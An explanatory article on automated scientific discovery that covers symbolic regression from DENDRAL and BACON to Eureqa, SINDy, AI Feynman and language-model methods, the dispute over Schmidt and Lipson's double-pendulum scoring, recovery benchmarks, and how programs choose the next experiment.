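# Automated scientific discovery with symbolic regression and robotic experiments, and the loss of human understanding

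## What it means to automate discovery

Automated scientific discovery is the use of computers, and sometimes laboratory robots, to do work that scientists ordinarily do themselves, such as finding a law in a set of measurements or deciding what to measure next. Researchers have pursued it since the 1960s. One approach is symbolic regression, in which a program searches for both the form and the constants of an equation that fits the data. A program that also controls laboratory equipment can then gather data to test its equations.

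In 2011 the physicist John Wikswo at Vanderbilt University, the engineer Hod Lipson at Cornell and their colleagues proposed such a system for living cells, which Wikswo named the Automated Biology Explorer, or ABE. Vanderbilt University's *Robot biologist solves complex problem from scratch* describes a plan in which Eureqa, the symbolic regression program that Lipson and his student Michael Schmidt had released in 2009, would derive equations for a cell's behaviour and direct a chip that ran the experiments. The software had passed a first test in *Automated refinement and inference of analytical models for metabolic networks*, where Schmidt, Vallabhajosyula and colleagues (2011) recovered the equations behind a simulated yeast cell, but the chip was still in development. Six years later Wikswo, Kolli and colleagues (2017) presented hardware for the same purpose at a physics meeting, in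 *Multichannel microformulators for massively parallel machine learning and automated design*. The drug company AstraZeneca partly funded the work.

Wikswo wanted the machine because the problem was so large. A cell produces 10,000 to 15,000 kinds of protein at any one time. Biological processes range in length from an atom to a whale and in duration from a billionth of a second to billions of seconds, and they interact across these scales, often in loops. He estimated that an accurate model of one mammalian cell would need between 100,000 and a million equations, compared with seven for the simulated yeast cell. In *A Biophysics and Bioengineering Perspective*, a talk to breast cancer researchers, Wikswo (2010) had already estimated what it would take to build a part-silicon, part-living system that would experiment on itself. A version confined to what happens outside cells would cost $3–4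 million and take three to five years, and one that reached inside them would cost $15–20 million and take five to ten years.

The same slides close with a worry that Lipson had voiced in 2009, that people might not be able to understand what the computer found and that getting it to explain itself might be "as hopeless as explaining Shakespeare to a dog". By 2011 he had an example. Eureqa had derived a set of compact equations from a biologist's measurements of single cells, and the biologist could not interpret them. Wikswo was less concerned because he expected the equations to let scientists control cells even if no one could explain them.

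### One protein, one equation

A very small biological system is enough to introduce the terms. Suppose that a cell makes a protein and steadily breaks it down, and that the protein also blocks the gene from which the cell makes it. Write x for the amount of protein and t for time in hours. One equation for this system is

dx/dt = k / (1 + x²) − d·x

Here x is a variable, a quantity that changes during the experiment, while k and d are parameters, numbers that stay fixed as x changes. The parameter k is the rate of production when no protein is present to block the gene, and d sets the speed of breakdown. This is a differential equation, so it gives the rate at which x is changing at each moment. A computer calculates x by starting from a known amount and adding up the changes over many short intervals.

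The term containing x² represents feedback, meaning that the amount of protein affects the protein's own production. It also makes the system non-linear, so effects are not proportional to causes. With k = 10 and d = 1, the protein settles at x = 2, where production, 10/(1 + 4), equals breakdown. Doubling k to 20 raises the level only to about 2.6, whereas it would double the level in a cell without the blocking.

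Non-linearity is a bigger problem with many variables than with one, because it undermines the standard way of doing experiments, in which a scientist varies one factor and holds the rest constant. In a non-linear system, the effect of changing two factors together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. For this reason, Wikswo wanted ABE to change many factors at once. Lipson told Communications of the ACM that nobody can picture a system of 18 variables, but a machine can work with such a system.

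Suppose a scientist has measurements of x and wants the equation. In ordinary regression, she supplies the form, in this case the right-hand side above, and the computer finds the values of k and d that bring the predicted curve closest to the measurements. The weakness is that the computer will return a best k and d even if the form is wrong, for example if she left out the blocking. In symbolic regression, she supplies only building blocks, which are the mathematical operations and variables that the search may combine. Wikswo's slides list the four arithmetic operations, constants, sine, cosine, the exponential and the logarithm.

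That freedom worsens an old problem, which statisticians call overfitting. A curve with ten adjustable constants can always be made to pass exactly through ten measurements, but if each measurement is slightly wrong, the curve reproduces the errors along with the protein's behaviour and will probably miss the eleventh measurement badly. A program that may try any form of equation can nearly always fit the data more closely with a longer one, so it needs some way to weigh length against accuracy.

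### The steps, and who takes them

For a system like ABE, discovery breaks down into six steps:

1. Choose the variables: decide what to measure and what the equipment can alter. In the example, that might be the amount of protein and the dose of a chemical that switches the gene on.
2. Choose the building blocks. A search without division could never write down the blocking term above.
3. Fit: search for equations that match the data so far.
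4. Choose an experiment, ideally one on which the surviving equations disagree.
5. Run it, which means moving fluids, keeping cells alive and reading instruments.
6. Interpret: work out what the terms of the equation stand for, and whether the result is new or useful.

A machine works in a closed loop when it fits equations to its data, uses the results to choose the next experiment, runs it and repeats, without a person choosing the experiments. The plan was for ABE to work this way. People would still decide which chemicals the chip could deliver and which signals it could read, and the program would choose what to vary within those limits. People would also interpret the results. Lipson said in the same article that, in the end, an expert has to look at the equations, ponder their meaning and decide whether they are of any use.

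Wikswo's slides describe two kinds of failure, using terms from the biologist Dennis Bray. An ontological failure occurs when the phenomenon depends on elements or laws outside the set that the investigator started with. In the list above, that is a mistake in the variables or the building blocks, and better fitting cannot repair it. Wikswo's remedy is to get more data, which helps only if the new data include the missing quantity. In an epistemological failure, the set is sufficient and the laws apply, but the investigator cannot understand the explanation they provide. Wikswo's remedy for this is "a smarter, bigger brain", and the slides then turn to machine learning. This remedy is odd, because a machine that finds the equation has only done the fitting, and Bray's second failure is about whether the person reading the result can understand it.

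### Prediction, control and understanding

Much of the disagreement about such machines comes from running together three achievements that can occur separately.

Prediction is saying correctly what will be observed. AlphaFold 2, a neural network, predicts a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its chemical units. Its developers' database now holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, considers AlphaFold 2 the most prominent success of AI in science. But he argues that prediction falls short of scientific autonomy, because people set the problem, fix the form of the inputs and outputs, select the training data and decide what counts as success.

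Control means choosing inputs that bring a system to a desired state. Wikswo's example is a type of white blood cell that can mature into a form that kills tumour cells or one that helps a tumour grow. He proposed using sensors, chemical inputs and automatic feedback to shift the balance towards the first form. Control can work with little prediction, as when a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without any forecast. Good prediction doesn't always make control possible either, since meteorologists can forecast a storm but can't stop it.

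Understanding here means being able to say why a result holds and to foresee roughly what would change it. Someone who knows that the protein in the example blocks its own gene can explain why doubling k raised the level by less than a third. She can also predict that if a mutation stopped the protein from attaching to the gene, the level would climb from 2 to 10, with k = 10 and d = 1. A person who has only a table of accurate predictions for the normal cell has no basis for predicting what the mutant would do. Foresight is a safer test of understanding than insight, which the mathematician Steven Strogatz described to Radiolab (2010) as the satisfying feeling of seeing the reasoning, because people also have that feeling about explanations that turn out to be false.

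Lipson's Creative Machines Lab claims that symbolic models, such as Eureqa's equations, have explanatory value that purely numerical models lack. Its best evidence is the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. According to another article in Communications of the ACM, ordinary machine learning might predict the pendulum's next position, whereas Eureqa produced equations for relationships that stay constant throughout the motion, such as the conservation of energy. Physicists recognised energy in these equations because they already had the concept, but biologists may have no such concept for interpreting an equation that describes a cell.

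### From DENDRAL to Eureqa

DENDRAL, the oldest ancestor of these systems, automated the narrow task of fitting molecular structures to data. It began at Stanford in 1965, when the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who was helping NASA look for life on Mars, suggested to the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum that a program might identify unknown molecules. Its data came from a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and sorts the fragments by mass. DENDRAL listed the ways a given set of atoms could bond, used chemists' rules of thumb to rule out implausible arrangements, and looked for the structure that best matched the fragments.

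In *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) attribute the DENDRAL program's success to the amount of chemical knowledge it contained. When Lederberg's team showed an early version to Carl Djerassi, Stanford's authority on mass spectrometry, he saw "how stupid the program was" and assigned members of his laboratory to help improve it. The finished program was faster than an expert and about as accurate, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*, but after more than a decade of development it could still analyse only certain families of compounds. Every hypothesis it could form was a diagram of atoms and bonds, a type of answer that people had chosen in advance.

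BACON, which Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the late 1970s, took up equations. It worked with a few rules. If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio; if one rises while the other falls, compute their product; if a result is constant, report a law. A worked example uses three invented planets, with D for distance from the sun and P for the time of one orbit:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
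|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so BACON takes the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that a later version also recovered the ideal gas law and could ignore irrelevant variables. King considers BACON important more for breaking the formation of a law into explicit operations than for the laws themselves, which physicists already had.

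The planetary data contain no measurement error, and a person chose the two columns. BACON had trouble with real data because it used a single error setting for everything. Żytkow, Zhu and Hussam (1990) point out in *Automated Discovery in a Chemistry Laboratory* that if a quantity V lies between 0 and 1, its higher powers crowd together towards zero, so a program that finds no pattern in V may wrongly report that V⁴ is constant.

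Jan Żytkow had worked on BACON. At George Mason University, he, Zhu and Hussam connected one of its descendants, FAHRENHEIT, to an electrochemical cell. King credits this work as the first in which an AI system directly controlled laboratory equipment. The program applied voltage pulses to a solution containing copper, lead and cadmium and measured the current. Each metal produces a peak in the current. The peak's position identifies the metal, and its height gives the concentration. In one 50-minute run, FAHRENHEIT tried seven pulse heights, collected 2,320 readings, located 21 peaks and found six regularities in how the peaks shifted and grew. Where the team could compare these findings with a chemist's, the two agreed within experimental error.

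People still did some of the work in the loop. An earlier run of 20 identical measurements had shown how quickly the mercury drop used as an electrode deteriorated, and a person had to change the procedure for the next experiment by hand. People also prepared the samples, and the researchers chose the one factor to vary, leaving pulse width, delay and concentration for later. Adam, the yeast-genetics robot that King's team described in 2009, went further and formed hypotheses about genes. It started from a model of yeast metabolism that its builders had supplied, whereas ABE was meant to start without a supplied model.

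Eureqa grew out of robot design. Lipson had been breeding control programs for robots by a procedure modelled on natural selection, using each robot's failures to correct the simulator that had produced it. He realised that the method would also work on equations. Wikswo heard him lecture about it in 2006 and approached him right after. Lipson and Schmidt put Eureqa online for anyone to download. It had more than 20,000 users by 2011, and the Creative Machines Lab later counted more than 40,000.

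Many of them were in business. Schmidt co-founded a company, Nutonian, to develop Eureqa commercially. It started in 2011 and raised at least $4 million, according to Xconomy's *DataRobot Buys Nutonian in Union of Accomplice-Backed A.I. Startups*, and it aimed at sales forecasts, manufacturing and stock trading as well as science. Its customers included NASA, the carmaker Audi and a seed company. In May 2017 DataRobot, a larger Boston firm, bought Nutonian for an undisclosed sum. DataRobot (2017) praised Eureqa for "easy-to-interpret predictive models" and wanted it above all for time series, which are measurements ordered by time, such as share prices by the minute. DataRobot's own business was prediction. Darrow (2017), in *This Data Crunching Startup Just Made a Big Acquisition*, gives the example of working out who is likely to default on a loan.

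## How symbolic regression finds an equation

Symbolic regression has to search far more equations than any computer could try one by one. *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) describes the method behind Eureqa, which considered only equations short enough to write on a sheet of paper. There are about 10¹⁰⁸ of these, before counting the different values their constants could take. The program searched by genetic programming, much as Lipson had earlier evolved control programs for robots. It keeps a population of equations, discards those that fit the data badly, and makes new ones by altering and combining the rest.

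### The evolutionary search

Most symbolic regression programs store an equation as a tree, in which each operation, constant and variable is a node. The tree for 10x/(2 + x) has seven nodes. Division is at the top and has two branches, one that multiplies 10 by x and one that adds 2 to x. Any branch is itself a valid expression, so the program can swap it for another and still have a valid equation. If the program instead cut written formulas at random places and joined the pieces, most of the results would be nonsense, such as "3 + ×".

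Schmidt and Lipson used a list of instructions instead. Each line loads a variable or a constant, or applies an operation to the results of earlier lines:

1. Load x.
2. Load 10.
3. Multiply line 1 by line 2.
4. Load 2.
5. Add line 1 to line 4.
6. Divide line 3 by line 5.

Lines 3 and 5 both use line 1, so the list represents a graph rather than a tree. A useful expression has to evolve only once, and several parts of the equation can then refer to it. The lists could have up to 128 lines. Some lines had no effect because no later line referred to them, so they could change freely until a mutation brought them into use.

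The search begins with random equations, 2,048 of them in the 2009 study. "They are all junk," Schmidt says of this first population in Science News' *Software Scientist*, but some are slightly less bad than others. To find out which, the program gives each equation a score. A common one is the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Here n is the number of measurements, yᵢ is a measured value and f(xᵢ) is the equation's prediction for it. Squaring keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling and makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

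The program then breeds new equations. In recombination, it cuts two parent lists at the same random line and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. In mutation, it changes an operation, a variable or a constant at random. Schmidt and Lipson set the probability of recombination at 75% and of mutation at 1%. Each child competes with the parent it most resembles, which stops copies of one mediocre equation from taking over the population. Schmidt and Lipson divided the population among 32 processor cores, with 64 equations on each, and mixed the groups every 1,000 generations.

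In a search for the equation of an ellipse, one line of descent began with x + x − c − y, where c is a constant, and reached y² + c·x² after two recombinations and eleven mutations. Near the end, the equation contained the factor (x + y − sin x). A random mutation replaced sin x with x, and the two x's cancelled, leaving y. The change survived because it lowered the error.

Constants need separate treatment, because a correct form with the wrong constants can fit worse than a wrong form. Mutation can adjust constants, but slowly. *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual modern arrangement, in which one part of the program proposes a form with blanks for the constants and another part fills them in. The second part starts from a guess and keeps changing the constants in whatever direction reduces the error, until no small change reduces it further.

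Fitting the constants often goes wrong with a form such as a·sin(bx + c). A wave of the wrong frequency can line up with a few of the peaks in the data, so that every small change to b makes the fit worse even though the right value is far away. The program then gives a correct form a bad score and discards it. When Wang and colleagues refitted discarded equations more carefully, nearly a quarter turned out better than the equations chosen over them, and in the worst case almost two-thirds did. Their method calculates the exact values of constants that only multiply a term, such as a. It searches for the others from several starting points, chosen because they produce very different curves.

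Scoring thousands of equations on all the data in every generation takes most of the computing time. Schmidt and Lipson reduced that time by scoring equations on small subsets of the data, which evolved alongside the equations. Their program kept 512 subsets of 128 points each, while the full recording of the double pendulum had 1,520 points. The subsets mutated and recombined, and the program favoured those that exposed bad equations quickly. Eureqa's method for requesting new experiments extends this idea to data that no one has collected yet.

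### Weighing error against length

Suppose that a scientist measures a quantity y at four values of x and gets the points (1, 3.33), (2, 5.00), (4, 6.67) and (8, 8.00). The values climb and then level off, like the speed of a reaction as its enzyme becomes saturated. A constant, the average of 5.75, has a mean squared error of about 3.08. The best straight line has an error of about 0.34, and 10x/(2 + x) has almost none. With the number of nodes as the measure of complexity, the candidates compare as follows, including two more that a search would soon come across:

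| Equation | Nodes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5.75 | 1 | 3.08 |
| 2 + x | 3 | 1.39 |
| 3.43 + 0.62x | 5 | 0.34 |
| 8.13 − 5.08/x | 5 | 0.18 |
| 10x/(2 + x) | 7 | 0.000006 |

The Pareto front is the set of candidate equations for which no other candidate is both simpler and more accurate. If two are equally long, only the more accurate one stays. If the constant, the straight line and 10x/(2 + x) were the only candidates, all three would be on the front, because each longer equation has a lower error. Adding 2 + x puts a fourth equation on the front. Adding 8.13 − 5.08/x removes the straight line, which is just as long and has nearly twice the error.

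The error falls by a factor of about 30,000 between five nodes and seven. Schmidt and Lipson call such a drop a cliff, and they treat the equation just after the drop as the likely law. Longer equations can still fit the data slightly better. A cubic, with four constants and 13 nodes, passes exactly through any four points, so here it removes even the tiny error from rounding the data to two decimal places.

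Noise makes the cliff smaller. Suppose that measurement errors push the four values alternately up and down by 0.3. The error of 10x/(2 + x) rises to 0.09, and that of the five-node equation, with its constants refitted, rises to 0.28, so the drop is now only a factor of three. The cubic still fits all four values exactly, but it predicts poorly elsewhere. At x = 16 the true value is 8.9, but the cubic predicts about 40 from the clean data and about −41 from the noisy data. This is why Schmidt and Lipson measured accuracy for the front on data withheld from the search.

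The front doesn't show which of its equations to believe. Looking for a cliff is a rule of thumb, and with noisy data there may not be one. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes a more principled alternative, minimum description length. This method adds the information needed to write down the equation to the information needed to write down its errors, and picks the equation with the smallest total. The cubic needs less information for its errors but more for the equation itself.

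### What stays constant in a double pendulum

In their main experiment, Schmidt and Lipson looked for a conservation law rather than a formula that gives y from x. A conservation law is a combination of measured quantities that keeps the same value while the quantities themselves change. A double pendulum is a hard test because its motion is chaotic at high energy, so a tiny difference at the start soon leads to a very different path. But its total energy stays constant except for what friction removes.

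A program asked to find something that never changes can return useless answers. Lipson told Science News that in an early attempt, the program returned 42. Any fixed number satisfies the request, and so does sin²x + cos²x, which equals 1 for every x. Banning such identities would not be enough, because infinitely many other expressions, such as 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²), change too little to notice.

Schmidt and Lipson's solution was to require that an equation predict how the variables change in relation to each other. Suppose that f(x, y) stays constant as a system moves. Write ∂f/∂x for the rate at which f changes when x alone changes, and ∂f/∂y for the same with y. Over a short time x changes by Δx and y by Δy, and the effects on f must cancel:

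(∂f/∂x)·Δx + (∂f/∂y)·Δy = 0, so Δx/Δy = −(∂f/∂y)/(∂f/∂x)

The left-hand ratio comes from the measurements and the right-hand one from the candidate equation. For example, a point moving round a circle of radius 5 is at (3, 4) and a moment later at about (3.04, 3.97), so the measured ratio is 0.04/(−0.03), or −1.33. At that point, the candidate x² + y² has rates of change of 6 in x and 8 in y, so it predicts −8/6, which is also −1.33. The candidate x + y predicts −1, which does not match the measurement. For the candidate 42, both rates of change are zero, so the predicted ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. The near-constant expression above contains no y, so it predicts a ratio of zero, which is wrong.

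The score averages the mismatch over all N measurements:

score = −(1/N) · Σ log(1 + |measured ratio − predicted ratio|)

A perfect equation scores zero. The ratio becomes very large whenever Δy is close to zero, and the logarithm keeps those few moments from dominating the score.

For the experiment, cameras followed infrared markers on a real double pendulum, and software converted the markers' positions into the two arms' angles, θ₁ and θ₂, and angular velocities, ω₁ and ω₂. The building blocks were addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine. After 30 to 40 hours on 32 processor cores, the program produced a front with its cliff at 32 nodes. The equation there was:

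k₁ω₁² + k₂ω₂² + k₃ω₁ω₂cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − k₄cos θ₁ − k₅cos θ₂

The first three terms are the energy of motion, and the last two are the energy due to height. The constants k₁ to k₅ combine the arms' masses and lengths, but data from a single pendulum isn't enough to work out how. To find out, Schmidt and Lipson simulated 100 double pendula with different masses and lengths, refitted the equation to each, and ran a second search for formulas that gave the constants. The only number that was the same for all the pendula was 19.6, twice the acceleration due to gravity.

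The equation the program found depended heavily on the data. When Schmidt and Lipson supplied only data from fast, chaotic motion, the program found conservation of angular momentum, which is simpler than the energy law and nearly true when gravity hardly matters. With data from only slow swings, it produced approximations that hold for small angles. It found the exact energy law when they combined the two kinds of data. Starting the search with terms from the laws of simpler systems, such as the single pendulum, cut the time to seven or eight hours.

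They also tried removing building blocks on the single pendulum. Without cosine, the program used sine shifted by a quarter of a turn, which is equal to cosine. Without sine or cosine, it returned ω² + 9.71θ² − 0.70θ⁴. This is close to the textbook approximation, which has 9.8 and 0.82 as the coefficients, but someone who didn't already know the answer would have had trouble recognizing a cosine in it.

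### How much physics went in

The paper claims that the program found these laws "without any prior knowledge about physics". The neuroscientists Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer disputed this, and they also argued that the published score could not have worked. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, accept the version for two variables. The double pendulum has four, and when several variables change at once, Schmidt and Lipson's formulas add a correction to each rate of change. For a pair x and y, the corrected rates are:

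A = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)·(Δx/Δy)

B = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)·(Δy/Δx)

The predicted ratio is A/B. Multiplying B by Δx/Δy gives A, whatever f is, so the predicted ratio always equals the measured one, and every equation gets a perfect score. In their supplement, Schmidt and Lipson work through the energy of the double pendulum and present the match as confirmation, although any function would have matched. Hillar and Sommer computed the score on Schmidt and Lipson's data for a simple oscillator and found it flat, as the algebra implies.

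Since the program evidently did find the energy law, they concluded that it must have used a different score, probably one with ordinary rates of change and no correction. That version works, but they showed that when one variable is the velocity of the other, the score already encodes a consequence of the standard equations of mechanics. One choice of sign leads to energy. The other makes the score Newton's second law, and it can then find the Lagrangian, a related function from which the equations of motion follow, only for systems simpler than a double pendulum.

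*Science* rejected their comment. Schmidt had written a rebuttal to a first version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), the same year. Schmidt and Lipson (2010) then repeated the claim about prior knowledge unchanged in their *Entry for the 2010 "Humies" Awards for Human-Competitive Results*.

The proof is correct for the calculation that the supplement works through. The supplement's general rule does allow another reading, however. With three variables, x, y and z, one can let z change along with x and leave y uncorrected. The predicted ratio becomes

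(∂f/∂y) / (∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂z)·(Δz/Δx))

and this equals minus the measured ratio only when f really is constant along the motion. A score of this kind would work with calculus alone and would assume nothing about mechanics except that some quantity is conserved. The paper doesn't make clear which calculation the program performed, and for a result that rests on its scoring rule, that is a serious gap.

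Schmidt and Lipson supplied a good deal of physics. They chose a system that was known to conserve energy and described it by angles and angular velocities. They report that the result depends on which variables the program is given. Positions alone lead to the shape of the path, velocities to energy laws, and accelerations to equations of motion. They also mixed fast and slow data in a way that led the program to the exact law, and they picked the final equation by hand from a list of about ten. "Without knowledge of physics" can fairly mean that nobody gave the program the formula for energy, but not that it would have found energy in whatever measurements a person ignorant of physics happened to make.

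Hills and colleagues (2015), in *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data*, explicitly built a physical assumption into their program. It assumes the principle of least action, under which a system follows the path that minimises a certain total, and searches for the Lagrangian used to calculate that total. This search also produced trivial answers, because some expressions satisfy the mathematical condition on every path. To exclude them, the team required a good candidate to satisfy the condition on the real path but fail it on a control path that the system had never taken.

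On simulated data for the Duffing oscillator, a standard non-linear system, the program found the textbook expression in under five seconds on a laptop, with constants correct to six decimal places. For a simple pendulum, it found an equation that predicted well only for swings the same size as those in the data. Data from several sizes of swing produced a longer equation that worked over a wider range but was still approximate. The team had to add sine and cosine to the building blocks and bias the search to get the exact expression.

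### Other ways to search

Genetic programming is one of several methods, and the main alternatives differ in how they cut down the number of equations to try.

Sparse regression avoids the open-ended search. The best-known version is SINDy, which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published in 2016. A person writes a library of possible terms, such as 1, x, x² and x³, and the program estimates dx/dt from the data and fits it as a sum of all the terms. The result might be 0.01 + 1.98x − 0.99x² + 0.02x³. The program deletes terms with small coefficients, refits the rest and repeats until the list stops changing, in this case at about 2x − x². The method is fast because the coefficients only multiply fixed terms, so fitting them is a routine calculation with one best answer. But the program can only choose terms from the library. The protein that blocks its own gene follows dx/dt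 = k/(1 + x²) − d·x, and no finite sum of powers of x equals the first term. To find this equation, someone would have to suspect the blocking beforehand and add a suitable term to the library.

AI Feynman, a program by the physicists Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, looks for properties of the unknown equation before it looks for the equation itself. Nemenman (2020) explains the steps in *AI theorist?*. The program first rules out equations whose units don't match, such as one that adds a length to a time. It then tries short polynomials and other simple forms before testing for symmetries. For example, if y depends only on the difference between x₁ and x₂, adding the same amount to both leaves y unchanged, and the program can replace the two variables with their difference. Real data rarely contain two measurements that differ in just this way, so the program trains a neural network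 to approximate the unknown function and runs the test on the network.

PySR, by Miles Cranmer, still uses genetic programming. It evolves many populations side by side, regularly simplifies the equations and refits their constants with a numerical optimiser, and returns the best equation at each level of complexity. Bartlett and colleagues call it widely used. Some newer programs search without randomness. Exhaustive symbolic regression, for example, tries every equation up to a set length, which guarantees that it misses none of them but limits it to short equations.

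Language models replace the random changes of a genetic search with informed guesses. In LLM-SR, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model takes a description of the problem and its variables and writes possible equations as short pieces of code, leaving the constants blank. An optimiser fills in the constants, and the best attempts go into the next request to the model. If the description mentions a spring with friction, the model can propose a friction term straight away, whereas a genetic search has to find one by chance. However, the model may just reproduce a textbook formula from its training data, which is not evidence that it can find a new one.

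### How often programs recover the true equation

Researchers usually test a program by generating data from a known equation and checking whether the program finds that equation. Udrescu and Tegmark reported in 2020 that, on a set of 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, AI Feynman found all of them and Eureqa found 71. Nemenman was impressed by the use of symmetry but pointed out how favourable the conditions were. AI Feynman needed about a million data points to detect the symmetries in Newton's law of gravitation, as well as the correct units for the gravitational constant, which Newton had to introduce. It often failed when the noise reached one part in 10,000, and few experiments are that precise.

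Those scores are now out of date, partly because language models can reproduce the Feynman equations from memory. In 2025 Shojaee and colleagues released LLM-SRBench, a set of 239 problems designed to make memory less useful. Some are physics formulas rearranged into unfamiliar forms, and others combine known scientific terms with invented ones. The best score for recovering the right form of an equation was 31.5%. Programs often predicted the data well with an equation of the wrong form, a problem that had seemed rare on the 100 Feynman equations.

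Some of this shortfall comes from poor fitting of constants. In 2026 Wang and colleagues replaced only the constant-fitting step in four programs, including PySR and LLM-SR. On LLM-SRBench, all four then recovered more correct forms and predicted more accurately. So the earlier scores understate how often the programs found the right form, since they sometimes discarded it after fitting its constants poorly. Researchers have also moved on from fixed benchmarks to equations that no one knows in advance. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026) covers both a rediscovery and new formulas for the amplitudes of water waves.

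A benchmark score also depends on whether there is a compact equation to recover and whether someone has supplied the right variables. Bartlett and colleagues advise using symbolic regression mainly when there is good reason to expect a concise relationship, and they warn that it works poorly with many interacting variables. Physicists can often narrow the search with symmetries and conservation laws. Nemenman doubts that biologists can do the same, since data from living systems need not be symmetric or follow short polynomials even when the underlying structure is fairly simple. He thinks working out what should replace those constraints is even harder than understanding why some equations can be found from a handful of measurements and others need millions.

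## How the program chooses the next experiment

How many measurements a program needs depends partly on which ones they are. Four points between x = 1 and x = 8 were enough to pick out the curve 10x/(2 + x) from its rivals. Suppose that the scientist had taken only the first two, 3.33 at x = 1 and 5.00 at x = 2. The equation 6.67(1 − 2^−x), where 6.67 is 20/3 rounded, fits them equally well. Weighing error against length doesn't help, because the second equation also has seven nodes once 2^−x is written as 0.5^x. Yet the first curve levels off at 10 and the second at 6.67. She needs another measurement, and a program can work out where to take it by comparing what the equations predict:

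| x | 10x/(2 + x) | 6.67(1 − 2^−x) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.29 | 4.31 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 8.33 | 6.66 | 1.67 |

If measurement errors are typically about 0.2, a measurement at x = 1.5 can't distinguish the two equations, because their predictions differ by only about an eighth of the error. At x = 10 the predictions differ by eight times the error, so a single measurement rules out one of the equations.

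### Scoring an experiment by disagreement

Model disagreement is the difference between what rival equations predict for the same experiment. With more than two equations, a program can use the variance of their predictions, scaled by the noise:

D(x) = (1/K) · Σ (fₖ(x) − f̄(x))² / σ²(x)

Here K is the number of equations that still fit the data, fₖ(x) is what equation k predicts for experiment x, f̄(x) is the average of the predictions, and σ(x) is the typical measurement error for that experiment. The program calculates D for many possible experiments and runs the one with the highest value. In the example, D is 0.004 at x = 1.5 and about 17 at x = 10. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the error only slowly, so the scientist would need more than 4,000 measurements at x = 1.5 to learn as much as from one at x = 10.

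Suppose the measurement at x = 10 is 8.33. This rules out the equation 6.67(1 − 2^−x), but the program can keep its form and refit the constants. The refitted equation, 8.4(1 − 0.62^x), gives 3.19, 5.17 and 8.33 at the three measured points, all within the noise. The program then has to look again for the point where the two remaining equations differ most. If the equipment can't go above x = 10, that point is at about x = 4.5, where they predict 6.92 and 7.42. The difference is only two and a half times the noise, so a single measurement would fall nearer to the wrong prediction about one time in ten. The program should therefore repeat the measurement before it discards either equation.

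Statisticians worked on this problem long before symbolic regression. In 1967 George Box and William Hill published a method for discriminating among mechanistic models, whose terms stand for identified parts and processes of the system. Their criterion compares the models in pairs, gives more weight to the more probable ones, and accounts for the uncertainty that imperfectly known constants add to each prediction. The formula for D leaves out this uncertainty, so it exaggerated how much the measurement at x = 10 would settle.

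Query by committee is a closely related method in machine learning. Several classifiers learn from the same examples and then vote on how to label new ones. A person labels the example on which the vote is most evenly split.

A more general approach is to choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain:

gain(x) = H(before) − average of H(after)

H measures uncertainty about which model is right, and the average covers all the results that experiment x might produce. Two equally probable equations amount to one bit of uncertainty. In the original example, an experiment at x = 10 should remove nearly all of it, while one at x = 1.5 should remove about 0.003 bits. The two scores rank these experiments the same way, but they differ in extreme cases. At x = 100, D rises to about 62, although the experiment at x = 10 was already almost certain to show which equation is right and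 no experiment can gain more than one bit. One absurd equation among twenty can also dominate D. However, D is much easier to calculate because it needs only the predictions, not an average over every possible result.

### The estimation-exploration cycle

*Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests* (Bongard and Lipson, 2005) turned the idea into a general procedure, the estimation-exploration algorithm, which alternates between two phases. In the estimation phase, the program evolves models, favouring those that reproduce all the results so far. In the exploration phase, it evolves possible tests, favouring those for which the best models' predictions differ most. It then runs the winning test on the real system, adds the result to the data and returns to the estimation phase. Models that predicted the result wrongly now score worse and tend to die out. This is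 a form of active learning, in which the program selects the data it will be given next.

The cycle works only if the models differ, because near-copies predict almost the same result for every experiment. Bongard and Lipson therefore evolved their models in two separate groups and chose tests for which the two groups' best models predicted different results.

One trial used 30 hidden machines, each of which takes a string of ten 0s and 1s and outputs yes or no. Each machine had ten internal states. The program was given the number of states but not the rules for moving between them, and each test fed in one string. For 21 of the 30 machines, the program found a perfect model with fewer tests than a version that picked strings at random. The other nine showed no significant difference. In one typical run, the program needed about 190 of the 1,024 possible strings, whereas an ordinary evolutionary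 search given the answers to all 1,024 never found a perfect model.

Some of the advantage came from finding rare answers. If a machine rejects nearly every string, random tests mostly produce rejections, which many wrong models would also predict. Tests chosen because candidate models disagreed about the result found more of the rare strings that the machine accepted. Bongard and Lipson also simulated networks of genes that switch one another on and off, and compared about 55 chosen experiments with about as many random ones. Choosing experiments helped more as the networks became larger and more densely connected. This is encouraging for biology, although the data came from the same kind of equations that the program was searching.

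Bongard and Lipson (2007), in *Automated reverse engineering of nonlinear dynamical systems*, extended the cycle to symbolic equations. They called the choice of experiments automated probing. The program picks starting values for the system so that the rival equations predict different behavior. Schmidt and colleagues later used the same principle on the yeast equations.

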